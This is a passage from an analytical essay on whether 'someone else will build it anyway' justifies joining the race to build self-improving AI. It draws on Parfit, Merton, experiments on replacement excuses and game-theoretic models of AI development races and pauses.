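The effect of taking a job that someone else would otherwise do depends on how employers respond when more people are willing to do the work. Suppose a hundred more chemists become willing to research weapons. If the laboratories have a fixed number of posts, the newcomers only displace others. If the laboratories are desperate for chemists, they may hire all hundred. If they end up employing forty more people than before, each newcomer has added, on average, two-fifths of a chemist to weapons research. Effective Altruism Concepts, an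 online reference work, notes that economists study such responses by estimating elasticities. The excuse that someone else will do it works completely only if the number of people doing the work does not rise at all.

People with rare skills are the least likely to be replaced by someone else who would do the same work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it warned readers against relying on it too heavily. It said that people who suit a job well are "probably not especially replaceable" and suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. Recursive launched with a small staff and plenty of money, so it probably wasn't turning away excellent researchers because it couldn't pay them. A gifted researcher who joins a company like that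 may well increase the total amount of work on self-improving AI.

Founders fit the method even less well. George's job was vacant before he heard of it, but nobody was advertising for someone to start Recursive. If its founders had stayed where they were, some of the investors' money would probably have gone to other AI companies, so part of what they did is replaceable. To show how much, they would have to trace where the money and the researchers would otherwise have gone, because they can't point to a rival candidate as George can.

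### Harms that people cause together

A deeper worry about comparing yourself with your replacement is that a whole industry can do terrible damage even if everyone in it does no worse than their replacement would. The Oxford Uehiro Centre raises this against MacAskill, quoting a commentator called Allen, who claims more than thirty years' experience on Wall Street. Allen asks how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made." Yet each of them could have said, perhaps truthfully, that another trader would have done the same deals.

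Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* why this troubles people who judge acts by their consequences. They can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, so they seem unable to condemn anyone when enough other people are doing the same thing, even though the combined result is bad.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, so if only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong. Parfit called this conclusion absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm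 by all acting differently.

The case of the two shooters fits an AI race better than it fits George's situation. George's rival will do nothing if George accepts the job, so there is no second shooter. But several companies are working on self-improving AI at the same time. If their work ended in disaster, and any one of them would have caused it alone, each would be like a shooter who excuses himself by saying the other shot would have killed the victim anyway.

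Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), which he marked as a very rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He distinguished the question of what I should do, where your choice is part of my circumstances, from the question of what we should do, where your choice is one of the things in question. Each of us can therefore act rightly while we together act wrongly, just as a group can be strong while each of its members is weak.

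Parfit's main example comes from another philosopher, Donald Regan. Two people each choose A or B. The result is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Once one of them has chosen A, the other should choose A too. Parfit pictures them on the lower of two peaks, where a step by either person alone leads downhill. In the case of the two shooters, the outcome is bad and neither can change it alone.

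According to the careful-leader argument, it might be best if all AI developers held back, but since others are building, a careful group that drops out makes things worse by leaving the field to the careless. On Parfit's later view, such a group could be right to build even though developers as a whole were acting wrongly. This is the strongest support moral philosophy offers the argument, but it applies only if the others would make the same choices whatever the careful group did.

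Refusing to take part seldom has exactly zero chance of changing the outcome. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit warns against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure that refusing to build dangerous AI would change nothing still has to consider the remaining 1%. The same reasoning applies to joining, which might also have a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

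### "Whatever I do" and "whatever we all do"

Critics who call the inevitability premise self-fulfilling are saying that the others' choices are not fixed. Their objection works like this.

1. Several groups could build a technology, and each would prefer that none of them did.
2. Each would still rather build it than leave it to the others.
3. Each expects the others to build it.
4. So each group builds it, and everyone's expectations come true.

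None of the groups would have started alone. Each correctly predicted that the others would start, and none chose foolishly given that prediction. But the prediction came true only because they all believed it.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his story, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors, and their rush to withdraw their money makes the rumour true. He also mentions two nations that think war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and eventually their expectation of war helps to cause it.

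In Merton's example of a bank run, a depositor can correctly say "this bank will fail whatever I do", because one person leaving their savings in won't save it, but not "this bank will fail whatever we all do", because it would survive if everyone left their savings in. The inevitability premise can be read in the same two ways, and only the second reading would show that treaties, laws and joint pauses are useless. A list of rival companies is evidence for the first reading, but it's easy to argue as if it supported the second.

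Success also doesn't show whether self-improving AI was inevitable or was built partly because people believed it was. Merton observes that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. If somebody builds self-improving AI in 2028, people who called it inevitable will feel vindicated, but it would have been built in both cases.

Parfit's draft describes a similar character, a "credible joker" who, in Regan's case, might tell each person that the other is going to choose A. Each would then have good reason to choose A, and they would miss the best result, for which Parfit blames the joker. An influential researcher who tells colleagues that everybody else is going to build self-improving AI may be sincere, but could have the same effect.

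The objection applies only if the belief starts out false, as Merton's definition requires. If even one capable group wants the technology for its own sake, somebody will build it whatever the reluctant groups believe. Recursive and Clune both give reasons for building it that don't depend on rivals. The objection is therefore strongest against people who would rather nobody built self-improving AI but are joining in anyway. Determined builders still need staff and investors, though, and some of those may join only because they think the technology will be built regardless. The belief can therefore speed up development even where it doesn't determine whether the technology gets built.

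Merton didn't think that correcting people's beliefs was enough to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. He credited deposit insurance and other banking laws with cutting American bank suspensions from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28. Insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money even if they expected others to. The comparison with AI is loose, because AI companies want to build AI, whereas depositors don't want their bank to fail. But it suggests that reluctant developers need some assurance about their rivals more than they need arguments against fatalism.

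A prediction can also change people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, as Merton notes in passing. Clune's 2019 warnings could have had this effect if they had persuaded society to organise against the danger.

### Founders and field leaders

The usual reply to the objection is that a single researcher can't choose for everyone. Glover answers the question "What if everybody did that?" the same way. A country that disarms because it would be best if all countries did might be destroyed because it was the only one. He thinks disarming alone would be noble, but that nobody who cares about consequences should recommend it. The reply is mostly right for a junior engineer deciding whether to join an AI company.

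The "someone else will" argument is weaker for a founder. I can treat other people's choices as fixed only as far as I can't change them. Williams dismissed the idea that George's example might influence other chemists, because George isn't "in a sufficiently public situation or role" and the others have probably made up their minds. But Clune has twice publicly urged other researchers to join the field. Someone who is trying to change other researchers' choices can't consistently treat those choices as fixed.

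In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit adds that doing the best you can, given what others do, may not be enough. He says you should also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better, and if you could persuade the group, you ought to. This advice seems to hold despite his later change of mind, because trying to persuade people is an individual act with consequences like any other. George could hardly have persuaded the world's weapons chemists to stop, but the founders of a well-funded company in a small field can at least get the others to listen.

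Glover's idea of a spiral shows how far such influence might go. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Similarly, when a small party gains votes, it starts to look worth voting for. A respected scientist who joins a field could draw in others by making it look more promising and respectable, and one who leaves could lead others to leave. Glover warns that it's very hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how steep it will be. A founder can't be sure of starting one, but has less excuse than George for ignoring the possibility.

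A leader's influence has limits. If Clune gave up his work on self-improving AI, Anthropic would be unlikely to stop automating its own AI work. The researchers most likely to follow him would be those who share his worries, so his departure might leave the field with a larger proportion of people who don't. Whether that would outweigh the benefit of a slightly slower race is partly an empirical question, so philosophical argument alone can't settle it.

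Besides building or walking away alone, however, a founder can try to get the other companies to stop too. Fanciullo argues in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action* that people can escape this kind of problem by making sure that each person's own act would make a difference. Each company could, for example, promise to stop if all the others did. Any company could then block the agreement, so none could say that its choice didn't matter.

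### What else inevitability supports

Williams concedes that examples like George's "arbitrarily cut off" other courses of action. George can only take the job or refuse it, while an AI researcher has many more choices. If self-improving AI will arrive whichever option the researcher picks, its arrival can't be a reason to prefer one of them. The choice depends on how each option affects when the AI arrives, how safe it is, or who controls it.

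Researchers could work on safety without trying to build the technology, and an example from Parfit supports this choice. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are ready to work the lift that will save them, which needs only four. A fifth person who could save ten lives elsewhere should do that instead, even though joining the larger rescue might feel more important. Similarly, if several companies are already racing to build self-improving AI, a careful researcher may do more good by working on whatever they are neglecting. Some safety research needs access to the builders' most advanced systems, but that is a reason for some safety researchers to work with an existing builder, and doesn't show that the world needs another one.

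Warning people also makes sense if the technology is coming, as Clune argued in 2019. So does lobbying for limits, since a law may delay a technology that nobody can prevent, or improve the rules under which it arrives. People expect floods, for example, and still regulate building on flood plains. If anything, inevitability makes this work more urgent.

Williams would say that refusing to build a technology can be right even if it gets built anyway. Glover quotes Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident writer, who said that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover distrusts this as a general rule, because it lets people keep their hands clean while others suffer the consequences. Yet he thinks Solzhenitsyn's example did immense good in Russia. Refusing to build dangerous AI can be self-indulgent when it's private and changes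 nothing, but a prominent researcher who refuses openly and explains why may persuade others to do the same.

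## Experiments on how people use the excuse that someone else would do it

Even a poor excuse can change what people do. Economists have tested how much the excuse "someone else will do it" affects behavior by offering people money to do something slightly wrong. They call this reasoning "replacement logic" or the "replacement excuse", and they call a person "pivotal" if their choice decides the outcome. In most of the experiments, they make participants less pivotal and count how many take the money.

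### A mouse or ten euros

Armin Falk and Nora Szech introduced the best-known method in *Morals and Markets* (2013). A participant can take €10 and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let the mouse live. According to *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), participants watch a video of mice dying and learn that a mouse they save will live for about two years in comfortable conditions. The experimenters reveal only afterwards that the mice were left over from animal research and that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed them all.

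*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that in the 2013 experiment, 45.9% of people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% of people trading in a market. The result became famous as evidence that markets erode morals. But people in the market decided repeatedly, while those deciding alone decided once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, then ran extra versions of the experiment and concluded that the repetition caused the difference.

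Traders in the 2013 market also had little room to use the excuse that someone else would do it. Each could make only one trade, so some refusals did save a mouse. To test the excuse, researchers needed a setting in which one person's refusal would probably make no difference.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues created one by putting people into groups of eight and giving each group eight mice. The rules were as follows.

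1. All eight people choose at the same time, without talking to one another.
2. Anyone who agrees to the killing gets €10, whatever the others choose. Anyone who refuses gets nothing.
3. If all eight refuse, all eight mice live.
4. If even one person agrees, all eight mice die.

Of the 128 people in groups, 58.6% took the money, and every group's mice were killed. Another 124 people each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0% of them took the money. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

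A refusal saves the eight mice only if the other seven people also refuse. If a participant thinks the probability of that is p, taking the €10 has a probability p of killing mice that would otherwise have lived. A participant who judges purely by consequences should therefore take the money unless the eight mice's lives are worth more than €10/p to them. That threshold is €20 if p is 50%, and €1,000 if p is 1%. Participants behaved roughly as this formula predicts, since those who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were much more likely to take the money. Using the formula, Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone.

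Under the formula, AI developers have less of an excuse than these participants do because, as Parfit pointed out, even a tiny chance of making a difference matters when the stakes are enormous. However, the founders of an AI company can also expect to gain far more than €10.

Falk and colleagues then used their estimates to calculate where behaviour would settle once people knew what to expect of one another. In groups of three people, with eight mice still at stake, more than one pattern of behaviour would be stable. Only 14.0% would take the money if people expected restraint, but 85.5% would if they expected others to take it. Either expectation would be self-fulfilling, as in Merton's bank run. In groups of eight, the only stable pattern is one where virtually everyone who judges by consequences takes the money. If AI development resembles this game, a few laboratories that trust one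 another could hold back, but restraint would be much harder with many laboratories.

### When the excuse is true

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or let the charity have €15, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled a joint donation of €120, and 58.3% of people chose selfishly. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, the selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

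None of the 15 groups gave anything. In every group, at least two people took the money, so nobody could have saved the donation by refusing alone. Anyone who reasoned that their own choice made no difference was therefore correct, but the charity would have received €1,800 if everyone had refused. The experiment separates the effect of one person's choice from the effect of everyone's choices together. It also shows why an excuse isn't false just because people use it selfishly, in the laboratory or in AI research.

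Wanting the money might have led participants to tell themselves that they were powerless. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 people with no stake in the choices to predict what the groups would do. Their predictions were about the same as the participants' own. Both the participants and these outsiders greatly overestimated the chance that one participant's choice would decide the outcome, whereas a self-serving person would have underestimated it. An AI researcher who believes that others will build dangerous AI may be equally sincere.

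Some people do look for the excuse, though. According to Ziegler and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper (Falk and Szech, 2016) found that almost a third of participants paid to make themselves less pivotal, apparently to feel less responsible for a doubtful outcome. This looks more like bad faith, but only a minority did it in one experiment, and it would be unfair to assume it of any particular researcher.

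### Going first

In a third version of the charity experiment, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another, and each could see what the earlier members had done. 72.1% took the money, and only two groups kept their donation. Once someone had destroyed a group's donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose after that took the money too. That isn't very damning, because they could do no further harm. The other eight gave up €10 just to avoid taking part, which is roughly the stance Glover discusses through Solzhenitsyn.

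Only 43.3% of the people who went first took the money, close to the rate for people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues suggest that they may have hoped to set an example, or may not have wanted to be the one who visibly destroyed the donation. On average, the people going first estimated a 31.3% chance that everyone else would follow their example. Everyone else did so in two of the 17 cases where the first person refused. When the same people went first again, 76.7% took the money.

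The experiment had only 30 first movers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the excuse. Still, it suggests that people find the excuse less persuasive when they can see that others will react to what they do. Founders and well-known researchers are often in that position, although few of them are the first to act.

### When a rival takes the trade

The group experiments resemble Parfit's two shooters more than George's job offer. A person who refuses the €10 doesn't pass it to anyone else, and the others make their own choices regardless. Ziegler and colleagues came closer to George's case by building a market in which a rival could take any trade that someone refused on moral grounds.

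Each market had five buyers and five sellers. Every trade made money for one buyer and one seller and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were quite profitable, but each of the last few gave the two traders only €0.20 to share. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so anyone who refused to trade reduced the number of possible trades. In another, anyone could make all 15 trades, so a refusal just left more trades for others. Each version had 100 participants.

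People made 78.3% of the possible trades when refusing could reduce the total, and 99% when others could replace anyone who refused. In the second case, 83% of participants tried to make the trades worth €0.20, though only 9% of the same people were willing to cancel a first donation for €0.20 when deciding alone.

A few selfish people could have made all the trades in the second version, so the total alone doesn't prove that anyone used the excuse. But most people who cared more than average about the donations also tried to trade. Ziegler and colleagues then formed groups with no extremely selfish or generous members, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

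The test most relevant to AI varied what people heard about their rivals. Ziegler and colleagues told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had tried to make a particular low-profit trade, and told others about one in which nobody had. Both accounts were accurate, but the researchers chose them to raise or lower expectations. Traders who heard about the busy session expected about seven of the nine others to try the trade, while those who heard about the quiet one expected fewer than four to try it. Among the traders who had to move first, 70% of those who heard about the busy session tried the trade, compared with 44% of those who heard about the quiet one.

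This is the best experimental support for the claim that predicting something is inevitable can help make it happen. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate the excuse, because someone who hears that everyone else traded may conclude that trading is acceptable, or may just copy them. Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to be pivotal, and the answers didn't correlate with how many rivals they expected to trade. The researchers suspect that the question was too difficult.

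Afterwards, people who had been in the markets where each participant could make several trades overestimated how selfish the others were. If the same thing happens in AI, reluctant builders will think the others are eager even when most are reluctant too, and each one's participation will seem to confirm that the rest can't be stopped.

The markets also provide evidence on the dispute about the 2013 experiment. In a version where each person could trade only once, Ziegler and colleagues compared traders with people who decided alone the same number of times. Over four rounds, 89% of the traders cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 59% of those deciding alone. Repetition made both groups more selfish, but it didn't explain the whole difference between them.

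### Whether a social norm helps

People may be less willing to use the excuse for something everyone agrees is wrong. A large experiment reported in *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015) supported this idea. When a clear norm condemned an action, people avoided it even if somebody else could do it instead, as though they cared about their own conduct and not the final result. When nobody was sure what was right, people were more willing to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place.

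The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) described "a clear pattern" in the data. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious in the published version, saying only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

Ziegler and colleagues found that participants cancelled donations for €1 in a market even though they knew there was a norm against it. On average, participants rated doing this as "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best. They disapproved about as much in the market where 99% of possible trades were made as in the markets with fewer trades. One participant wrote afterwards, "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow."

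The two results may be compatible. "Somewhat inappropriate" is a fairly weak norm, and people may find it easier to ignore in a fast market where nine others are bidding than in a simpler experiment. At most, the evidence suggests that a norm can help if it is clear and people expect others to follow it. Researchers don't have a clear norm against building self-improving AI, and several well-funded companies work on it openly. If Bartling is right, the excuse should have the most influence in this kind of setting.

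### Putting the excuse into words

Danzer and Holzmann (2025) supplied the excuse in *Excuse My Behavior*, whereas in most of these experiments participants had to think of it themselves. In a preregistered survey, 2,369 people in Germany chose between a cheap product and one that caused less carbon pollution, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey. The trips were imaginary, but for a fifth of the participants, one choice had real consequences. They either received the price difference in cash or triggered a donation to a carbon-reduction charity.

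One group read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing. A similar statement about a cotton T-shirt made people 5.4 points more likely to make the selfish choice, but that result is only marginally significant. A statement about apples from New Zealand had no clear effect. Giving people the background facts without the excuse also made no clear difference. These results come from a preliminary draft.

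Telling people instead that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it had a larger effect, making them 12.1 points more likely to fly. This excuse and the replacement excuse contradict each other on what other people will do, but both make the passenger's choice seem harmless. The empty-seat excuse also made participants think that more people would choose the flight, though it implied the opposite, so people evidently don't think such excuses through very carefully.

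Participants guessed that 53% of the others would choose the flight, but only 35% did. Danzer and Holzmann have registered a follow-up experiment to test whether correcting such mistakes changes people's choices. The equivalent for AI would be an honest survey of how many researchers would rather nobody built self-improving AI.

### A rival with fewer scruples

Falk and colleagues give a political example that is much closer to the careful-leader argument. In 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would gladly supply the weapons "with nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues recognise that this argument is more refined than "someone else will", because it claims that the replacement would do more harm, but they suspect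 that it is often still just an excuse.

Their experiments can't show whether that suspicion is right. The mouse dies whether a thoughtful person or a careless one takes the €10, and UNICEF loses the same €1.50 whoever makes the trade. The participants, many of them students, had no way to do the harmful thing more safely than a rival and no reason to think it might benefit the world, whereas Clune believes that his work might benefit the world and that he can do it more safely than a rival would.

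A closer test could offer anyone who took the €10 the chance to rescue one of the eight mice by spending an hour on a dull task. Before deciding whether to take the money, participants would say whether they planned to do the task. The experimenters could then count how many people took the money because they intended to rescue a mouse, and how many of them stayed for the hour.

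## Mathematical models of development races

In a mathematical model of a race, unlike in the experiments with mice and donations, the harm can depend on who wins. Game theorists write down what each competitor can do and what it stands to gain, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. The results show which premises of the careful-leader argument are consistent with each other, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody has data on races to superintelligence.

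### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

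A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and a large μ means that skill matters much more.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams have chosen the same safety level s, one of them can consider lowering its own level by a tiny amount ε.

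1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing adds se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(en). This is the equilibrium, unless it comes to more than 1, in which case every team chooses total safety.

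Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners on safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams take more care. If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. Its expected utility would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking gives the second team no advantage if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is larger than e.

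With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk. But adding teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Information about capability also raises the risk, since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners.

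These teams all have the same values, and the leader is safe only if it is far ahead. Even a careful newcomer can therefore raise the risk by joining the race. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If a newcomer joins 0.1 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, even though the newcomer doesn't win. This happens only because the newcomer might cut corners too. If it could prove that it never would, the leader could stay at 0.6.

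The same payoffs also imply that a leading team can sometimes reduce the risk by giving up the race, a consequence Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. With two teams, e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80% if both compete. If the leader instead visibly binds itself to total safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk then falls to about 20%, provided the rival cuts no more safety than it needs to.

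### Luck, secrecy and promises

The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). When m is 0, each country has an even chance, and when m is very large, the higher score almost always wins. Risk usually rises with m, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances more.

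Luck also changes the finding about knowledge of rivals' progress. Countries that can see each other's progress may cut corners if they find they are close, or feel less pressure if they find they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads are close to decisive. They give the example of the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Overestimating rivals can therefore make a race worse, and people who cite their rivals to justify joining a race have a reason to overestimate them.

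In another version, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, for example because both countries carry out dangerous tests. Each country then takes even fewer precautions, because its rival shares the benefit. If AI laboratories that finish second still switch on their systems, a careful winner doesn't remove the danger from those systems.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises to work safely. In its model, developers work either safely or unsafely, and unsafe work costs less and is faster. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Above 78%, developers choose safety by themselves. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely, but they copy whoever is most successful and end up working unsafely.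 Below 33%, unsafe work is better for everyone.

Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to work safely. If a developer promises and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to promise is not punished. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to work safely if the other developer also promises, work unsafely if it doesn't, and punish cheats. This conditional commitment works without forcing anyone to promise. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers still cheat.

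The model is seriously limited as a guide to superintelligence because it assumes that a disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's gains. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the basic model, describes this risk as "personal". If a disaster also killed bystanders, the conclusion that recklessness is best for everyone when the risk is below 33% would no longer follow. The case for enforceable promises doesn't rely on that conclusion.

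### One more competitor

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding a laboratory to the race. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data. If the three laboratories followed a common rule that maximized their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

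The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will wait. With N laboratories, each will wait another month only if this cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The total comes to 8.3% a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that, and most of the rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%.

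The modelled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures count against the premise that one more entrant hardly matters. They assume that adding laboratories changes the total hazard only if it changes how fast the laboratories work. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, laboratories may slow down as more rivals enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

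Restraint by one laboratory also reduces the risk. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it is well above the zero implied by the argument that someone will build it anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. However, a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. This is the closest these models come to supporting the careful-leader argument, though it supports a public project more directly than a startup that has to satisfy investors.

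### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the premises trade off. Suppose that without the careful group, the chance that somebody builds the technology is 0.9 and the risk of disaster if they do is 0.20, so the total risk is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. If the group joins, the chance of building rises to 0.95. Once built, the technology carries a 0.10 risk of disaster if the group leads and a 0.22 risk if a rival leads, which is higher than before because the extra competition makes rivals hastier.

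If the group has a 30% chance of leading, total risk is 0.95 × (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.22) = 0.175, so joining lowers the risk slightly. If it has a 10% chance, total risk is 0.198, so joining raises the risk. The group breaks even at about 25%, which is the chance it would have if it joined three equally matched rivals, so joining them would barely change the risk even though the group is less than half as dangerous as they are.

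The result depends heavily on inevitability. If joining raises the chance of building from 0.5 to 0.6, total risk goes up from 0.10 to 0.110, even if the group has a 30% chance of leading. Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point as follows:

| Assumption | Chance of leading needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 25% |
| Somebody will certainly build it either way | 17% |
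| Joining doesn't make rivals more dangerous (0.20) | 11% |
| Joining makes rivals much more dangerous (0.25) | 40% |
| The group is less careful than it hoped (0.15) | 44% |
| Joining raises the chance of building from 0.5 to 0.6 | 44% |

If somebody will certainly build the technology and joining has no effect on rivals, the break-even point falls to zero, and any chance of leading justifies joining. People who find the careful-leader argument obvious may be assuming both conditions.

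The calculation includes only disasters. Someone who expects great benefits from the technology, as Clune does, would see a higher chance of it being built as partly good, and so could accept a lower chance of leading.

### Who gains from a pause

Socher objected that a pause keeps the current leader in front. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rule that makes every team choose total safety slows all the teams equally, so the leader still wins, as Socher says.

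But the others may gain as well. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety without the rule is 0.2, so the leader expects a payoff of 0.2 and each of the others expects 0.1. The rule raises these payoffs to 1 and 0.5, five times as high for everyone. If e = 1, the others think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so they get nothing either way. In this model, that is the only case in which a pause helps the leader alone.

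In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a disaster can be worse than losing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and a country that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs each country C. If the winner takes everything, each country gains 0.15 × (P + C) when both pause instead of racing, where P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice.

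Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the laggard has a 12% chance. If a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize, the leader gains 0.13 of the prize's value from a joint pause and the laggard gains only 0.02, so Socher is nearly right. If a disaster also does each of them harm equal to four times the prize's value, they gain 0.73 and 0.62.

A laggard may still break the pause. With one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues use, racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard will pause too only if a disaster would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once that ratio passes about 1.4. Between those two ratios, the leader pauses and the laggard races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),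 a laboratory study, reports similar behaviour in people. If companies behave the same way, there is reason to be wary when a company that is behind opposes a pause.

However, higher stakes don't always produce restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. A country that expects its rival to go ahead regardless can't escape the danger by waiting, and may also lose the prize.

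A common reply to Socher is that keeping the leader in front could be good, because a secure lead leaves more room for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formula s = Δ/e supports this, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. A joint pause preserves the lead, whereas a leader that pauses alone uses it up. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that the effect of a lead depends on how hostile the rivals are. When they are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version.

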